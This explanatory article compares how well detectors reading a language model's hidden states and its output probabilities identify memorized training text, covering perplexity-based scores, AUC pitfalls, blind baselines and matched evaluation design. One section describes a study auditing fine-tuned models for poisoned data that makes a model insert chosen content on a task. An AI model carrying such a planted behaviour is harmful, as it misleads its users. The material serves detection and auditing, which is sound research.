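# Do detectors built on a language model's internal states find memorized text better than its output probabilities do?

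## Memorized text, and the scores computed from a model's outputs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and some of that writing can be recovered from the model afterwards. Given the right opening words, the model may reproduce a software licence, a news story or a private person's telephone number exactly as it appeared in the training data. Researchers call this memorization. It matters to people whose personal details or copyrighted books were in the data, and to anyone who reads a model's test results, because a model that was trained on the test questions can answer them without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

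Developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers have built detectors that give a text a score for a particular model. The score is meant to separate text that the model saw or memorized from other text. Many detectors compute it from the probabilities the model outputs for each possible next word. Others use the model's internal states, the vectors from which it calculates those probabilities. Any comparison between the two kinds depends on what the detector is supposed to find, and researchers studying memorization have tried to detect at least three different things.

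### Membership, recitation and contamination

The simplest target is membership. A text is a member if it was in the model's training data, whether or not the model retained any of it, and a non-member otherwise. Testing a membership detector requires reliably labeled texts of both kinds, and the most reliable labels come from models with a public training set. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia models, which were trained on a public text collection called the Pile. For each subject area, they took 1,000 members from the Pile's training set and 1,000 non-members from its held-out test set.

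When a developer keeps the training set secret, researchers use dates to label texts as members or non-members. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called WikiMIA from 394 Wikipedia event pages created after the start of 2023 and 394 much older ones. Models trained before 2023 cannot have been trained on the newer pages, but the two groups also differ in period. This is one reason researchers use blind baselines, which are classifiers that use only the text and never query the model. Both kinds of label remain in use. *Gap-K%* (2026) tests its detector on WikiMIA and on MIMIR, the package in which Duan and colleagues released their data.

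A researcher who trains the model can also plant the text. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small model's training data. They then compared its probability under the model with that of the same sentence containing each of the other numbers they could have planted. The planted sentence was the most likely.

Even with good labels, the line between members and non-members is blurred because texts share phrases. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's non-member Wikipedia texts also occur in its training set.

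Verbatim recitation, a narrower target, means that a model given a prompt continues it with the exact words of a training text. Researchers assign the label by running the model to see whether it does this. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives the commonly used definition. A string is extractable with k tokens of context (a token is a word or a piece of one) if it directly follows some k-token prompt in the training data and the model produces it from that prompt under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), this all-or-nothing match is still the most common way to measure memorization.

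An exact match over a few tokens is weak evidence of memorization, because a capable model can produce the right words by ordinary prediction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training corpus is public. It prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in the training data and 5,000 from after the training cutoff. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the later ones, so predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent recitation. When the match had to run for 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 percent. A long match is therefore good evidence of memorization, but a failed match is weak evidence that the model didn't train on the passage, since more than 99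 percent of the training passages failed the 50-token test.

Benchmark contamination means that test questions, or close variants of them, were in the training data. Researchers can label it by searching a public corpus for the questions, comparing the date of the test with the model's training cutoff, or mixing the questions into the training data themselves. In a controlled study, Shi and colleagues found that detection gets harder as the training set grows, and easier when an example occurs more often or the learning rate is higher. Contamination is close to membership, except that it includes reworded questions, which membership scores can miss. When Duan and colleagues altered a tiny fraction of the tokens in member texts, the usual membership scores classed the results as non-members, often more firmly than they classed real non-members.

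### From hidden states to next-token probabilities

A transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo, first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with a vector from a learned table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step adds information from earlier positions to the vector, and a small feed-forward network adds a further correction that it computes from the vector itself. The vector at position t after a given layer is the hidden state of that token at that layer, and in large models it has thousands of entries. After the last layer, L, the model normalizes the hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix W with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores z, the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

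$$z = W\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h_t^{(L)}\big), \qquad p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

In a single pass over a text, a language model converts its last layer's hidden state at every position into a probability distribution over the next token. An output score is any number computed from these distributions. The logit lens applies the same final step to the hidden state of an earlier layer.

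Output scores and hidden states also differ in who can obtain them. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, distinguish black-box access, where an investigator sees only what the model returns to a query, from white-box access, where the investigator can also see the model's internal activations. Anyone can download an open-weight model and read its hidden states, even if the developer has never released the training data.

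### Perplexity and the attempts to repair it

Let the tokens of a text be $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gave to $x_i$ after the tokens before it. The mean log-loss and the perplexity are

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i, \qquad \mathrm{PPL}(x) = e^{\mathcal{L}(x)}$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing evenly among ten tokens at each step. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5, their negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.223, 0.051 and 0.693. The mean is 0.268, so the perplexity is e^0.268, or 1.31. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, and therefore their perplexity, so the simplest membership detector flags every text with a perplexity below a threshold.

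However, low perplexity has causes other than memorization. Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Secret Sharer* that any decent model of English will give "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* when they sorted text generated by OpenAI's GPT-2. Much of the text with the lowest perplexity was one phrase repeated many times, or something as common as the numbers from 1 to 100.

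The opposite error is possible too, because a model can recite a text to which it gives a very low probability. Greedy decoding picks the top-ranked token at each step, and that token can have very little probability if every other token has less. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives an extreme example, a 50-token continuation whose first token has a probability of 99 percent and whose other 49 have 1 percent each. Greedy decoding would produce it every time, yet its total probability is about 10⁻⁹⁸ and its perplexity is about 91.

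The zlib ratio is a repair for repetitive text. It divides the log-perplexity, which is the same number as the mean log-loss, by the size of the text after compression with zlib, an ordinary file compressor:

$$\mathrm{Z}(x) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(x)}{\text{size of } x \text{ under zlib, in bits}}$$

Suppose a song's refrain and a news report of the same length both have the perplexity of the four-token example, 1.31. The refrain is repetitive and compresses to 320 bits, while the report compresses only to 960. Dividing the mean loss, 0.268, by the compressed size gives 0.00084 for the refrain and 0.00028 for the report. A low ratio suggests memorization, so the score flags the report, which the model predicts easily even though it compresses poorly. The comparison uses texts of equal length because compressed size grows with length and mean loss does not, so a longer text gets a lower ratio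 whether or not the model has memorized it.

A file compressor registers repeated strings but has no grammar and no general knowledge, and for that reason a second language model can serve as a closer yardstick. The reference-model ratio is

$$\mathrm{R}(x) = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(x)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

where the reference is a smaller model, or one with different training data. If the target has a mean loss of 0.268 on two texts, and the reference has 0.30 on one and 0.90 on the other, the ratios are 0.89 and 0.30. Only the text with the ratio of 0.30 is unusually easy for the target in particular. (Duan and colleagues subtract the two losses instead of dividing them.) The weak point is the choice of reference. It should come from similar but separate data, and separate collections of web text tend to overlap. Duan and colleagues tried a range of reference models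 and found that most of them performed poorly.

Shi and colleagues attacked a different weakness, the averaging. A new text may be easy for the most part and still contain a few words that the model finds very unlikely, and a mean over all the tokens buries them. Their score, Min-K%, keeps only the set S of the k percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\ln p_i$$

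A higher score suggests that the text was in the training data. With k = 25, Min-K% keeps only the token with probability 0.5 from the four-token example, which gives a score of −0.693. A text whose four tokens all had probability 0.765 would have the same perplexity, 1.31, but a score of −0.268, so Min-K% would rank it as more likely to be in the training data. Shi and colleagues chose k = 20 after trying five values on a validation set.

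*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to misclassify unseen text made up of common words as training data, because such text also lacks very unlikely tokens.

All of these scores use one entry from each distribution, the probability of the token that did come next. Output entropy uses the whole distribution:

$$H_i = -\sum_v p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\,\ln p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

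A model can give its top token, "people", a probability of 0.6 after two different prompts and still have different entropy after each. The entropy is 0.67 if one other token has the remaining 0.4, and 1.23 if four other tokens have 0.1 each. If "people" does come next, both positions add 0.51 to the log-loss, so perplexity doesn't distinguish them. Entropy also doesn't depend on which token comes next, so one can compute it while the model is still writing. It shares perplexity's main defect, though, because it is just as low in the middle of a proverb as in the middle of a memorized letter.

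Min-K%++, a successor of Min-K%, also uses entropy. It takes each token's log-probability, subtracts the mean log-probability under the model's distribution at that position, and divides by the standard deviation. It then averages the lowest k percent of these values. The mean it subtracts is the negative entropy. An unlikely token therefore lowers a text's score less where the model spread probability over many tokens than where it put nearly all of it on a different token. The method needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which closed models such as GPT-3 do not provide.

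### The GPT-2 experiment of 2020

Carlini, Tramèr and their co-workers used several of these scores to rank text generated by GPT-2. They generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens with each of three methods. The first sampled from an empty prompt, choosing at each step among the 40 most likely tokens. The second started at a high temperature, which flattens the probabilities and makes the text more varied, and lowered it over the first 20 tokens. The third started from 5 to 10 tokens of web text. The researchers ranked each set in six ways and took 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each ranking, 1,800 in all. One of four authors then searched the web for each sample, and OpenAI checked the samples against GPT-2's training data. The table gives the number of memorized texts in each 100 samples, and the last column gives each row's total.

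| Ranking | Empty prompt | Falling temperature | Web-text prompt | Out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 | 51 |
| Ratio to GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 | 141 |
| Ratio to GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 | 116 |
| zlib ratio | 59 | 46 | 67 | 172 |
| Lowest perplexity in any 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 | 119 |
| Ratio to the same text in lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 | 135 |

The rankings turned up 604 distinct memorized samples, some of them under more than one ranking. Perplexity alone did badly, and every ranking that compared it with something else did better. Ranking by the zlib ratio turned up more than three times as many memorized texts as ranking by perplexity alone, from the same pool and without a second neural network.

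The counts cover only the top of each list, and nobody checked how many memorized samples each ranking left further down. The rankings also found different kinds of text. The zlib ratio mostly found widely copied text, such as headlines and licence files, and only one random-looking string, such as an identifier or encoded data. The comparisons with the small and medium versions of GPT-2 found 13 and 10 such strings respectively, which are more worrying for privacy.

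Perplexity can also do well on other material. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ranked the output of CodeParrot, a GPT-2 model that writes Python code, by perplexity, by a two-model ratio and by the zlib ratio. With each method, over 97 percent of the top 100 outputs contained memorized code. However, CodeParrot's 20,000 outputs yielded more than 40,000 distinct memorized snippets, and a ranking is unlikely to do badly when so much of the pool is memorized.

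### Judging a detector: AUC and the low-false-positive range

The number of hits among the top hundred depends on how common memorized text is in the pool. Most later work reports the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on this. The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive, such as a member, above a randomly chosen negative; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The curve plots the true-positive rate (the share of members the detector flags) against the false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags) as the threshold moves from strict to lax.

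On WikiMIA, Shi and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K%, 0.67 for perplexity, 0.66 for comparison with a smaller reference model and 0.65 for the zlib ratio. Duan and colleagues drew members and non-members from the same collection and found scores close to chance. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Pile as a whole, perplexity reached 0.513, the zlib ratio 0.515, Min-K% 0.521 and the reference comparison 0.558. No score passed 0.6 in any subject area outside GitHub code. They attribute these results to training that makes only about one pass over a huge corpus, and to phrases that members and non-members share. They also suggest that earlier results looked better because the non-members were newer than the members. Their benchmark, MIMIR, avoids this shift because its members and non-members come from a single shuffled pool, according to *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*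 (2025). Recent figures remain modest. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), perplexity averages an AUC of 0.62 and the reference comparison 0.53 over five open models, on the shortest texts in their original wording.

A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless when false accusations must be rare. Suppose a test set has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Ten of the non-members are so predictable that they score above every member, and the other 990 score below every member. Each member outranks 990 of the 1,000 non-members, so the AUC is 0.99. If the detector may falsely accuse at most one non-member in a thousand, the threshold must be above nine of the ten predictable texts. It is then also above every member, so the true-positive rate is zero. Someone who wants to accuse a developer of copying a particular book needs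 a false-positive rate this low. Perplexity is vulnerable to this problem because predictable non-members are the texts it misclassifies.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) documented such a failure in an image classifier in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. Thresholding the loss was right 60 percent of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but it caught no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Among the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, which the method ranks as the most likely members, it was right 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Among the 1 percent with the highest loss it was always right, so in effect it detected non-members. They also describe the reverse case, a detector that identifies 0.1 percent of members without error and guesses on the rest. Its AUC is only about 0.51, yet it completely breaches the privacy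 of those few people. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) attributes the weakness to using one threshold for every text, which cannot separate a non-member that is easy to predict from a member that is hard to predict. The thorough remedy is to set a separate threshold for each text by training many more models, some with the text and some without it, and measuring the typical loss in each case. Duan and colleagues observe that this is often impractical for large language models.

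## What hidden states could add, and how a fair comparison would measure it

A model calculates its next-token probabilities from its last layer's hidden states, so researchers can compute any output score from those states, but they cannot recover the states from perplexity alone. An ideal detector that reads hidden states should therefore do at least as well as one that reads outputs. A real detector can do worse with the extra information because researchers have to train it on a limited number of labeled texts.

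### The argument from information

Let M be 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member. Let R stand for all the hidden states of a text, including the vectors that enter the first layer, which identify the tokens. For a given model, any output score S is a fixed function of R, so S = f(R). For every detector g that uses S, there is then a detector g(f(R)) that uses R and gives the same verdict on every text. The general result is the data-processing inequality:

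$$I(M;S) \le I(M;R)$$

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

At the last layer, hidden states and output probabilities may contain nearly the same information. A model calculates tens of thousands of logits from a hidden state with a few thousand entries, so someone with the full probability distribution at a position can normally solve for the normalized hidden state. Any advantage for hidden states has to come from earlier layers, or from information lost when a score such as perplexity reduces the distributions to one number.

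A probe also has to learn how to use the information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz that separates the two matters. A probe's average log-loss in predicting the labels is

$$\text{probe loss} = H(M) - I(M;R) + \varepsilon$$

where H(M) is the uncertainty about the labels before seeing anything, and ε is the error the probe makes in approximating the true probabilities. With equal numbers of members and non-members, H(M) is 0.693. Suppose the output scores carry 0.05 of information and a simple classifier uses them with an error of 0.01. Its loss is 0.653. If the hidden states carry 0.08 but the probe's error is 0.06, its loss is 0.673. The probe had more information and still did worse.

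The error tends to grow with the number of dimensions. A threshold on perplexity has one number to fit, while a linear probe on a hidden state with 4,096 entries has 4,096 weights. With 400 training texts, the probe can separate members from non-members perfectly under almost any assignment of labels, including a random one, so its accuracy on those texts doesn't show whether it can detect members.

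Researchers often average a text's hidden states into one vector before they train a probe, which causes a different loss because the average does not determine the text's perplexity. For example, a model with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, might have a hidden state that is a single number h and give A a probability of 1/(1 + e^−h). In each of two short texts, the next token is A at both positions. The hidden states are 0 and 0 in one text and 3 and −3 in the other. Both pairs average to 0, so no probe on the average can tell the texts apart, yet their perplexities are 2.0 and 4.7. The data-processing inequality covers the full set of hidden states but gives no guarantee for a summary of them.

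Even without averaging, a trained probe can do worse than the model's own output matrix. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) predict the next token from a hidden state in two ways, with a linear probe they train and with the logit lens. They expect the probe to do worse at the last layer, where the logit lens is the model's own output step, and they treat the probe's result as a lower bound on what the hidden state contains.

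### Is the loss all a detector needs?

One well-known theorem implies that hidden states should add nothing at all. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, start from the fact that training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different sets of parameters θ. They assume that the probability of ending up with a particular set is

$$P(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i m_i\,\ell(\theta,x_i)\Big)$$

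where m_i is 1 if example x_i was in the training data and 0 if it was not, ℓ is the loss, and the temperature T measures how much chance there is in training. Under this assumption, a text affects the outcome of training only through its loss. If λ is the share of members among the candidates and the rest of the training set is known, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that x is a member:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{member})}{P(\text{non-member})} = \frac{\tau(x)-\ell(\theta,x)}{T} + \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

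τ(x) is the typical loss on x of models trained on the same data without x. When the rest of the training set is unknown, the best test averages the resulting probability over the possibilities.

If T = 0.5 and there are equal numbers of members and non-members, a text with a loss of 2.0 and a typical loss of 3.0 has log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.88. If the typical loss is also 2.0, the probability is 0.5, the same as before the loss was measured. Once both losses are known, the hidden states cannot change the probability, because the parameters enter the formula only through ℓ(θ, x).

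The theorem doesn't show that perplexity is enough, because using one perplexity threshold for every text treats τ as constant. Estimating τ properly means training models without the text. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained 30 extra models to do this for a small image classifier. Separate thresholds raised the accuracy of their membership test only from 77.1 to 77.6 percent, and the estimated thresholds all lay close to one central value.

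Hidden states could be useful in practice even if the theorem held exactly, because they contain a good deal of information about how hard a text is to predict. A probe could learn to estimate τ from them and so beat a plain perplexity threshold. An output classifier might match the probe if it also had a second model's loss on the same text, so the probe's advantage would not mean that hidden states contain evidence of training that the loss lacks.

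*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still cites the 2019 result as a reason to study only black-box methods. In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) reject that reading because the assumption about P(θ) suits a training procedure with carefully designed noise and a learning rate that shrinks to zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters from small random batches of data, takes a finite number of steps at a learning rate that stays well above zero.

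Their own derivation has assumptions too. The loss must be roughly quadratic near the minimum that training approaches, training must have settled into a steady state around it, and removing one example must leave both the minimum loss and the curvature there unchanged. Without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, their score for a text x becomes

$$\frac{\ell(\theta,x)}{1+\mu} - \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\lVert d_x\rVert^2 + 2\,d_0\cdot d_x\Big), \qquad d_x = H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta,x)$$

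where η is the learning rate, μ the momentum (how far each update carries on in the direction of earlier ones) and n the number of examples. The gradient ∇ℓ measures how the loss on x responds to each parameter, and the Hessian H measures the curvature of the training loss. Together they give d_x, which approximates the size and direction of the change that x would make to the parameters. The vector d_0 is the same quantity for the rest of the training data. Nobody can compute either from the outputs alone.

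This score reached an AUC of 0.703 on a data set of shopping records, using a network with only 32 hidden neurons. The loss alone reached 0.531, and a strong black-box method that trains many reference models reached 0.644. On one set of small images, the new score reached 0.542 and the black-box method 0.568. On another, the new score reached 0.594 and the black-box method 0.578. The new score had an advantage, however, because it assumes that the investigator knows every other training record, and it does far worse without them. Suri and colleagues therefore compared it with a black-box method that had the same knowledge, on a smaller version of the shopping data, and the new score still led by 0.791 to 0.737. They say it remains unclear how far the best possible black-box test would fall short.

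This weakens the case for dismissing white-box methods but gives little support for using hidden states in particular. The extra terms need gradients and curvature, which a single pass over a text doesn't provide. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) reports that extending an existing black-box attack to all of a network's activations did not improve its accuracy. According to Suri and colleagues, the same study found the layers nearest the output most informative, while later work on face images found the layers nearest the input more useful. Because the theory doesn't cover hidden states and the early experiments conflict, only a direct comparison can settle whether hidden states help.

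### Hidden states describe the text as well as the training

The main difficulty in such a comparison is that a hidden state primarily reflects the text's topic, language, style and often its period. If the members are news stories from 2019 and the non-members are from 2024, a probe can learn to recognize the year. It would then separate the two groups just as well on a model trained on neither.

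Differences between the groups can also affect output scores, since recent topics may be harder for a model to predict. But perplexity is a single number, and a difference in dates can change it only by making the texts easier or harder to predict. A probe can use whichever direction, among thousands of dimensions, best tracks the date. Differences between the groups therefore tend to favor the internal detector, and larger differences can give it a larger false advantage.

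A blind baseline predicts whether a passage was in the training data from the text alone, without querying the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) point out in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that its AUC should be 0.5 on a sound test, because nothing in the wording would predict membership.

They build such baselines in three simple ways. The first is to extract every date in a text and predict "member" if they all fall before a cutoff. The second is to train a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. The third is to pick out words and short phrases that occur in many members and few non-members, and predict "member" for any text that contains one. Because a word-based classifier can always fit chance patterns in its training texts, they train it on 80 percent of the texts and test it on the other 20. These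 crude methods beat the best published detectors on all eight evaluation sets examined.

### Building a matched evaluation

A matched evaluation starts from one collection of labeled texts, which the researcher divides into training, validation and test parts. Related texts have to stay in the same part, because if passages from one novel appear in both the training and test parts, a classifier can label the test passages by recognizing the characters' names.

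The researcher then trains three classifiers on the same labeled training texts. The output-only classifier receives output scores such as perplexity, entropy, the zlib ratio and Min-K%. The internal-only classifier receives hidden states, and the combined classifier receives both. The researcher uses the same kind of model for all three and puts equal effort into tuning each. Many comparisons fail at this step because they set a trained probe against a bare perplexity threshold. The probe has learned what members look like in this collection from hundreds of labeled examples, which the threshold does not use.

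The comparison includes a combined classifier because a higher AUC for the internal-only classifier doesn't show that its information is new. If the combined classifier clearly beats the output-only one, the hidden states contribute something that the chosen output scores lack. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes similar measures of what a representation adds beyond a baseline for a particular family of predictors. The result may depend on that family, because a different kind of classifier might extract more from either source.

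Alongside these three, the comparison includes a blind baseline trained on the same split and a run with shuffled labels. In the shuffled run, the researcher assigns "member" and "non-member" at random, then retrains and tests the probe. The AUC should be near 0.5, and a higher value points to a fault such as duplicate texts across the training and test sets. Shuffling cannot detect a difference in dates between members and non-members, because it breaks the link between label and date. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) explains that researchers have used related control tasks since 2019 to separate what a probe can learn from what the representation contains.

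Dai and colleagues apply both controls. They count a probe as informative only if it beats a blind baseline built from word frequencies and surface statistics, and if the same probe with shuffled labels stays at chance. On Wikipedia texts divided by date, their linear probe for Qwen2-7B reaches an AUC of 0.78 around layer 20, well above the blind baseline. On two sets of texts from the later training of Tulu 3, another open model, it reaches 0.553 and 0.605 at the second-to-last layer. Neither control compares the probe with output scores, so a probe can pass both without outperforming those scores. It can also pass by picking up differences between the texts that word counts miss. Qwen2-7B's hidden states probably capture the period of a Wikipedia article better than word frequencies can, which helps the probe when the texts are divided by date.

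To deal with this objection, a researcher can train a fresh probe, using the same texts and labels, on the hidden states of a second model that never saw the members. The second model should be as similar as possible to the first, for example the same network before the fine-tuning that introduced the members. Any success the new probe has at identifying members comes from the texts themselves, since the second model never trained on the members.

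*Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes Pythia models for distinctions other than membership, uses several controls of this kind: probes on the untrained model, on token counts, and on random numbers in place of hidden states. An untrained network is a weak control for membership, though, because it has not learned to represent topic or period. A model trained without the member texts is a better control.

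Dai and colleagues compare members with non-members using a difference-in-differences. They average the change in a score between the base model and the trained model over the members, then subtract the average change for the non-members. In one of their experiments, they used reinforcement learning to push a model to reconstruct candidate texts. This made the model worse overall at predicting the right tokens, but less so on the members, and the gap reached 0.20 in log-loss at the last layer. The change in the members' scores alone would not have shown this gap.

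The researcher should also choose the layer using the validation texts, and use the test texts only once. A model with 32 layers offers 32 probes, and reporting whichever scores best on the test texts would overstate its performance, because the top score is partly luck. *Learning to Read Out* acknowledges this problem in its own search over output matrices, where it chooses the best matrix after scoring every item and describes the result as an upper envelope.

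### A worked example

Suppose a researcher carries out this procedure with 200 members and 200 non-members in the test part, and gets the following invented results.

| Classifier | What it receives | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline | The words of the text | 0.72 |
| Output-only | Perplexity, entropy and similar scores | 0.74 |
| Internal-only | Hidden states | 0.78 |
| Combined | Both | 0.79 |

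The internal-only classifier scores 0.04 above the output-only one. If the researcher had instead compared it with an untrained perplexity threshold, which might reach 0.66 on these texts, the lead would have been 0.12, and two thirds of that would have come from training only one detector. The combined classifier scores 0.05 above the output-only one, so the hidden states seem to add something to the outputs. The outputs add little to the hidden states, since the combined classifier is only 0.01 above the internal-only one.

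The blind baseline, which doesn't use the model at all, already gets 0.72, so these texts are a poor test of membership. The hidden states' lead of 0.04 could come entirely from capturing more about the texts themselves. Suppose the researcher repeats the work on a similar model that never saw the members, and gets 0.71 from its outputs and 0.77 from its hidden states. Training on the members would then have raised the output-only result by 0.03 and the internal-only result by 0.01, so the outputs would show the clearer trace of training even though the hidden states have the higher AUC. If the clean model's hidden states had given only 0.72, training would have raised the internal-only result by 0.06, and the hidden states would show the clearer trace.

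All of these gaps are small, and an AUC measured on a few hundred texts is uncertain. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the standard error of an AUC of size A, measured on n₁ positives and n₀ negatives:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). At an AUC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. The standard error is then about 0.024 with 200 texts in each class and 0.049 with 50. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, so 50 texts per class cannot distinguish an AUC of 0.75 from one of 0.66 or 0.84.

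Choosing the layer on the test texts inflates the internal detector's score. If all 32 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best layer's score would on average be about two standard errors too high, or 0.05 with 200 texts per class. That is more than the lead in the example. Neighboring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller.

The formula describes one AUC at a time, and the question is about the difference between two. Treating the results of 0.74 and 0.78 as independent gives their difference a standard error of 0.034, and an interval from about −0.03 to 0.11. But both classifiers scored the same texts. If the test part happens to contain many unusually predictable non-members, both will suffer, and the difference between them changes less than either AUC does. The variance of the difference is

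$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}^2=\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2$$

where r is the correlation between the two estimates. With r = 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.015 and the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.07, which excludes zero. With 50 texts per class and the same correlation it would run from about −0.02 to 0.10.

A paired test estimates the correlation from the data. In a paired bootstrap, the researcher draws a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, then computes both AUCs on it and records the difference. Repeating this thousands of times gives a spread of differences, which provides the confidence interval for the difference. The separate intervals for the two AUCs overlap widely in this example, so checking whether they overlap is no substitute for the paired test.

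### Same prompts, same positions: a poisoning audit

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) made a comparison with much of this matching in *Localize-and-Detect*, but they were looking for poisoned training data, not memorized text. In the attack they study, someone adds a few examples to a model's fine-tuning data so that the model inserts chosen content, such as a particular name, whenever it does one kind of task. An auditor with both the original and the fine-tuned model ranks 141 candidate tasks by how much the two models differ on each. A good signal puts the poisoned task near the top.

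The output signal compares the two models' next-token probabilities at every position of the same continuation and averages the differences. One internal signal compares averages of the final layer's hidden states, and the other compares averages of that layer's attention outputs. The output signal ranked the right task in the top three for 73 of the 108 poisoned models, compared with 25 for the hidden-state signal and 29 for the attention-output signal.

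The first comparison was unequal because the output signal used 4,229 prompts and the internal signals used 705. Sun and colleagues therefore recomputed the output signal on the same 705 prompts. It found 66 tasks instead of 73, so the extra prompts explained only a small part of its lead. In a paired test, the output signal found 38 tasks that the attention signal missed, while the attention signal found only one that the output signal missed. If the two signals were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a billion trials.

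Averaging the hidden states before comparing them might have put the internal signals at a disadvantage. A smaller experiment on three tasks avoided this by comparing the two models position by position for every signal, on the same prompts and tokens. The output signal ranked the poisoned tasks 3rd, 10th and 37th, while the cosine distance between hidden states ranked them 15th, 25th and 66th. However, none of these signals used a probe trained on labeled examples, which might have found more in the same hidden states.

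The internal signals did much better when the auditor could also compare against clean fine-tuned models. Both then placed the right task in the top three for all 108 poisoned models. But in the three-task experiment, the attention signal with this extra reference also ranked the task first in clean models that had trained on it with honest answers. It was detecting fine-tuning on the task, which is not evidence of poisoning. Leaving those clean models out of the test would have made the signal look like a perfect poisoning detector.

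### When position does the work

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, studied models that caption images and sometimes mention objects that are not there. They tested two detectors that use output probabilities and five that use internal signals. They also tested a blind baseline that ignores the words and uses only how far into the caption the object's name appears.

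Invented objects tend to come late in a caption, so a baseline that counts tokens did well. Averaged over six models, it had an AUC of 0.797. The two output scores, log-likelihood and entropy, had 0.703 and 0.719, and the five internal detectors ranged from 0.732 to 0.813. In the usual comparison, which omits this baseline, the best internal detectors would beat entropy by about 0.09, but the token count alone beats it by about 0.08.

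Chen and colleagues tested whether the internal detectors depended on position by deleting the sentences before an object, which moved it closer to the start of the text, and recording how its score changed. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with filler, which removed their content but kept the object in roughly the same place. Position accounted for about 93 and 98 percent of the change in the two detectors based on attention, and for 67 and 20 percent in two detectors that compare image and text representations. When the researchers asked one model to describe the least obvious objects first, invented objects moved toward the start, and the performance of the two attention-based detectors fell almost to chance.

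Similar problems can affect detectors of memorized text. If the memorized examples in a test are longer than the others, or if the researcher reads the hidden state at a later position in them, a probe can learn length or position instead of memorization. A blind baseline should therefore include both length and position.

Chen and colleagues also trained combined classifiers, starting with token position and adding one group of detectors at a time. They measured these by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which guessing scores about 0.23 for this model. Position alone scored 0.51. Adding the two attention-based detectors raised the score only to 0.53, the other three internal detectors raised it to 0.66, and the two output scores added another 0.05. An ideal detector with all the hidden states would have gained nothing from the output scores, because it could compute them itself.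 But the five internal detectors each reduce the internal states to a single number, which loses some of the information in the output probabilities.

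## Logit-lens timing: how early the final token becomes top-ranked

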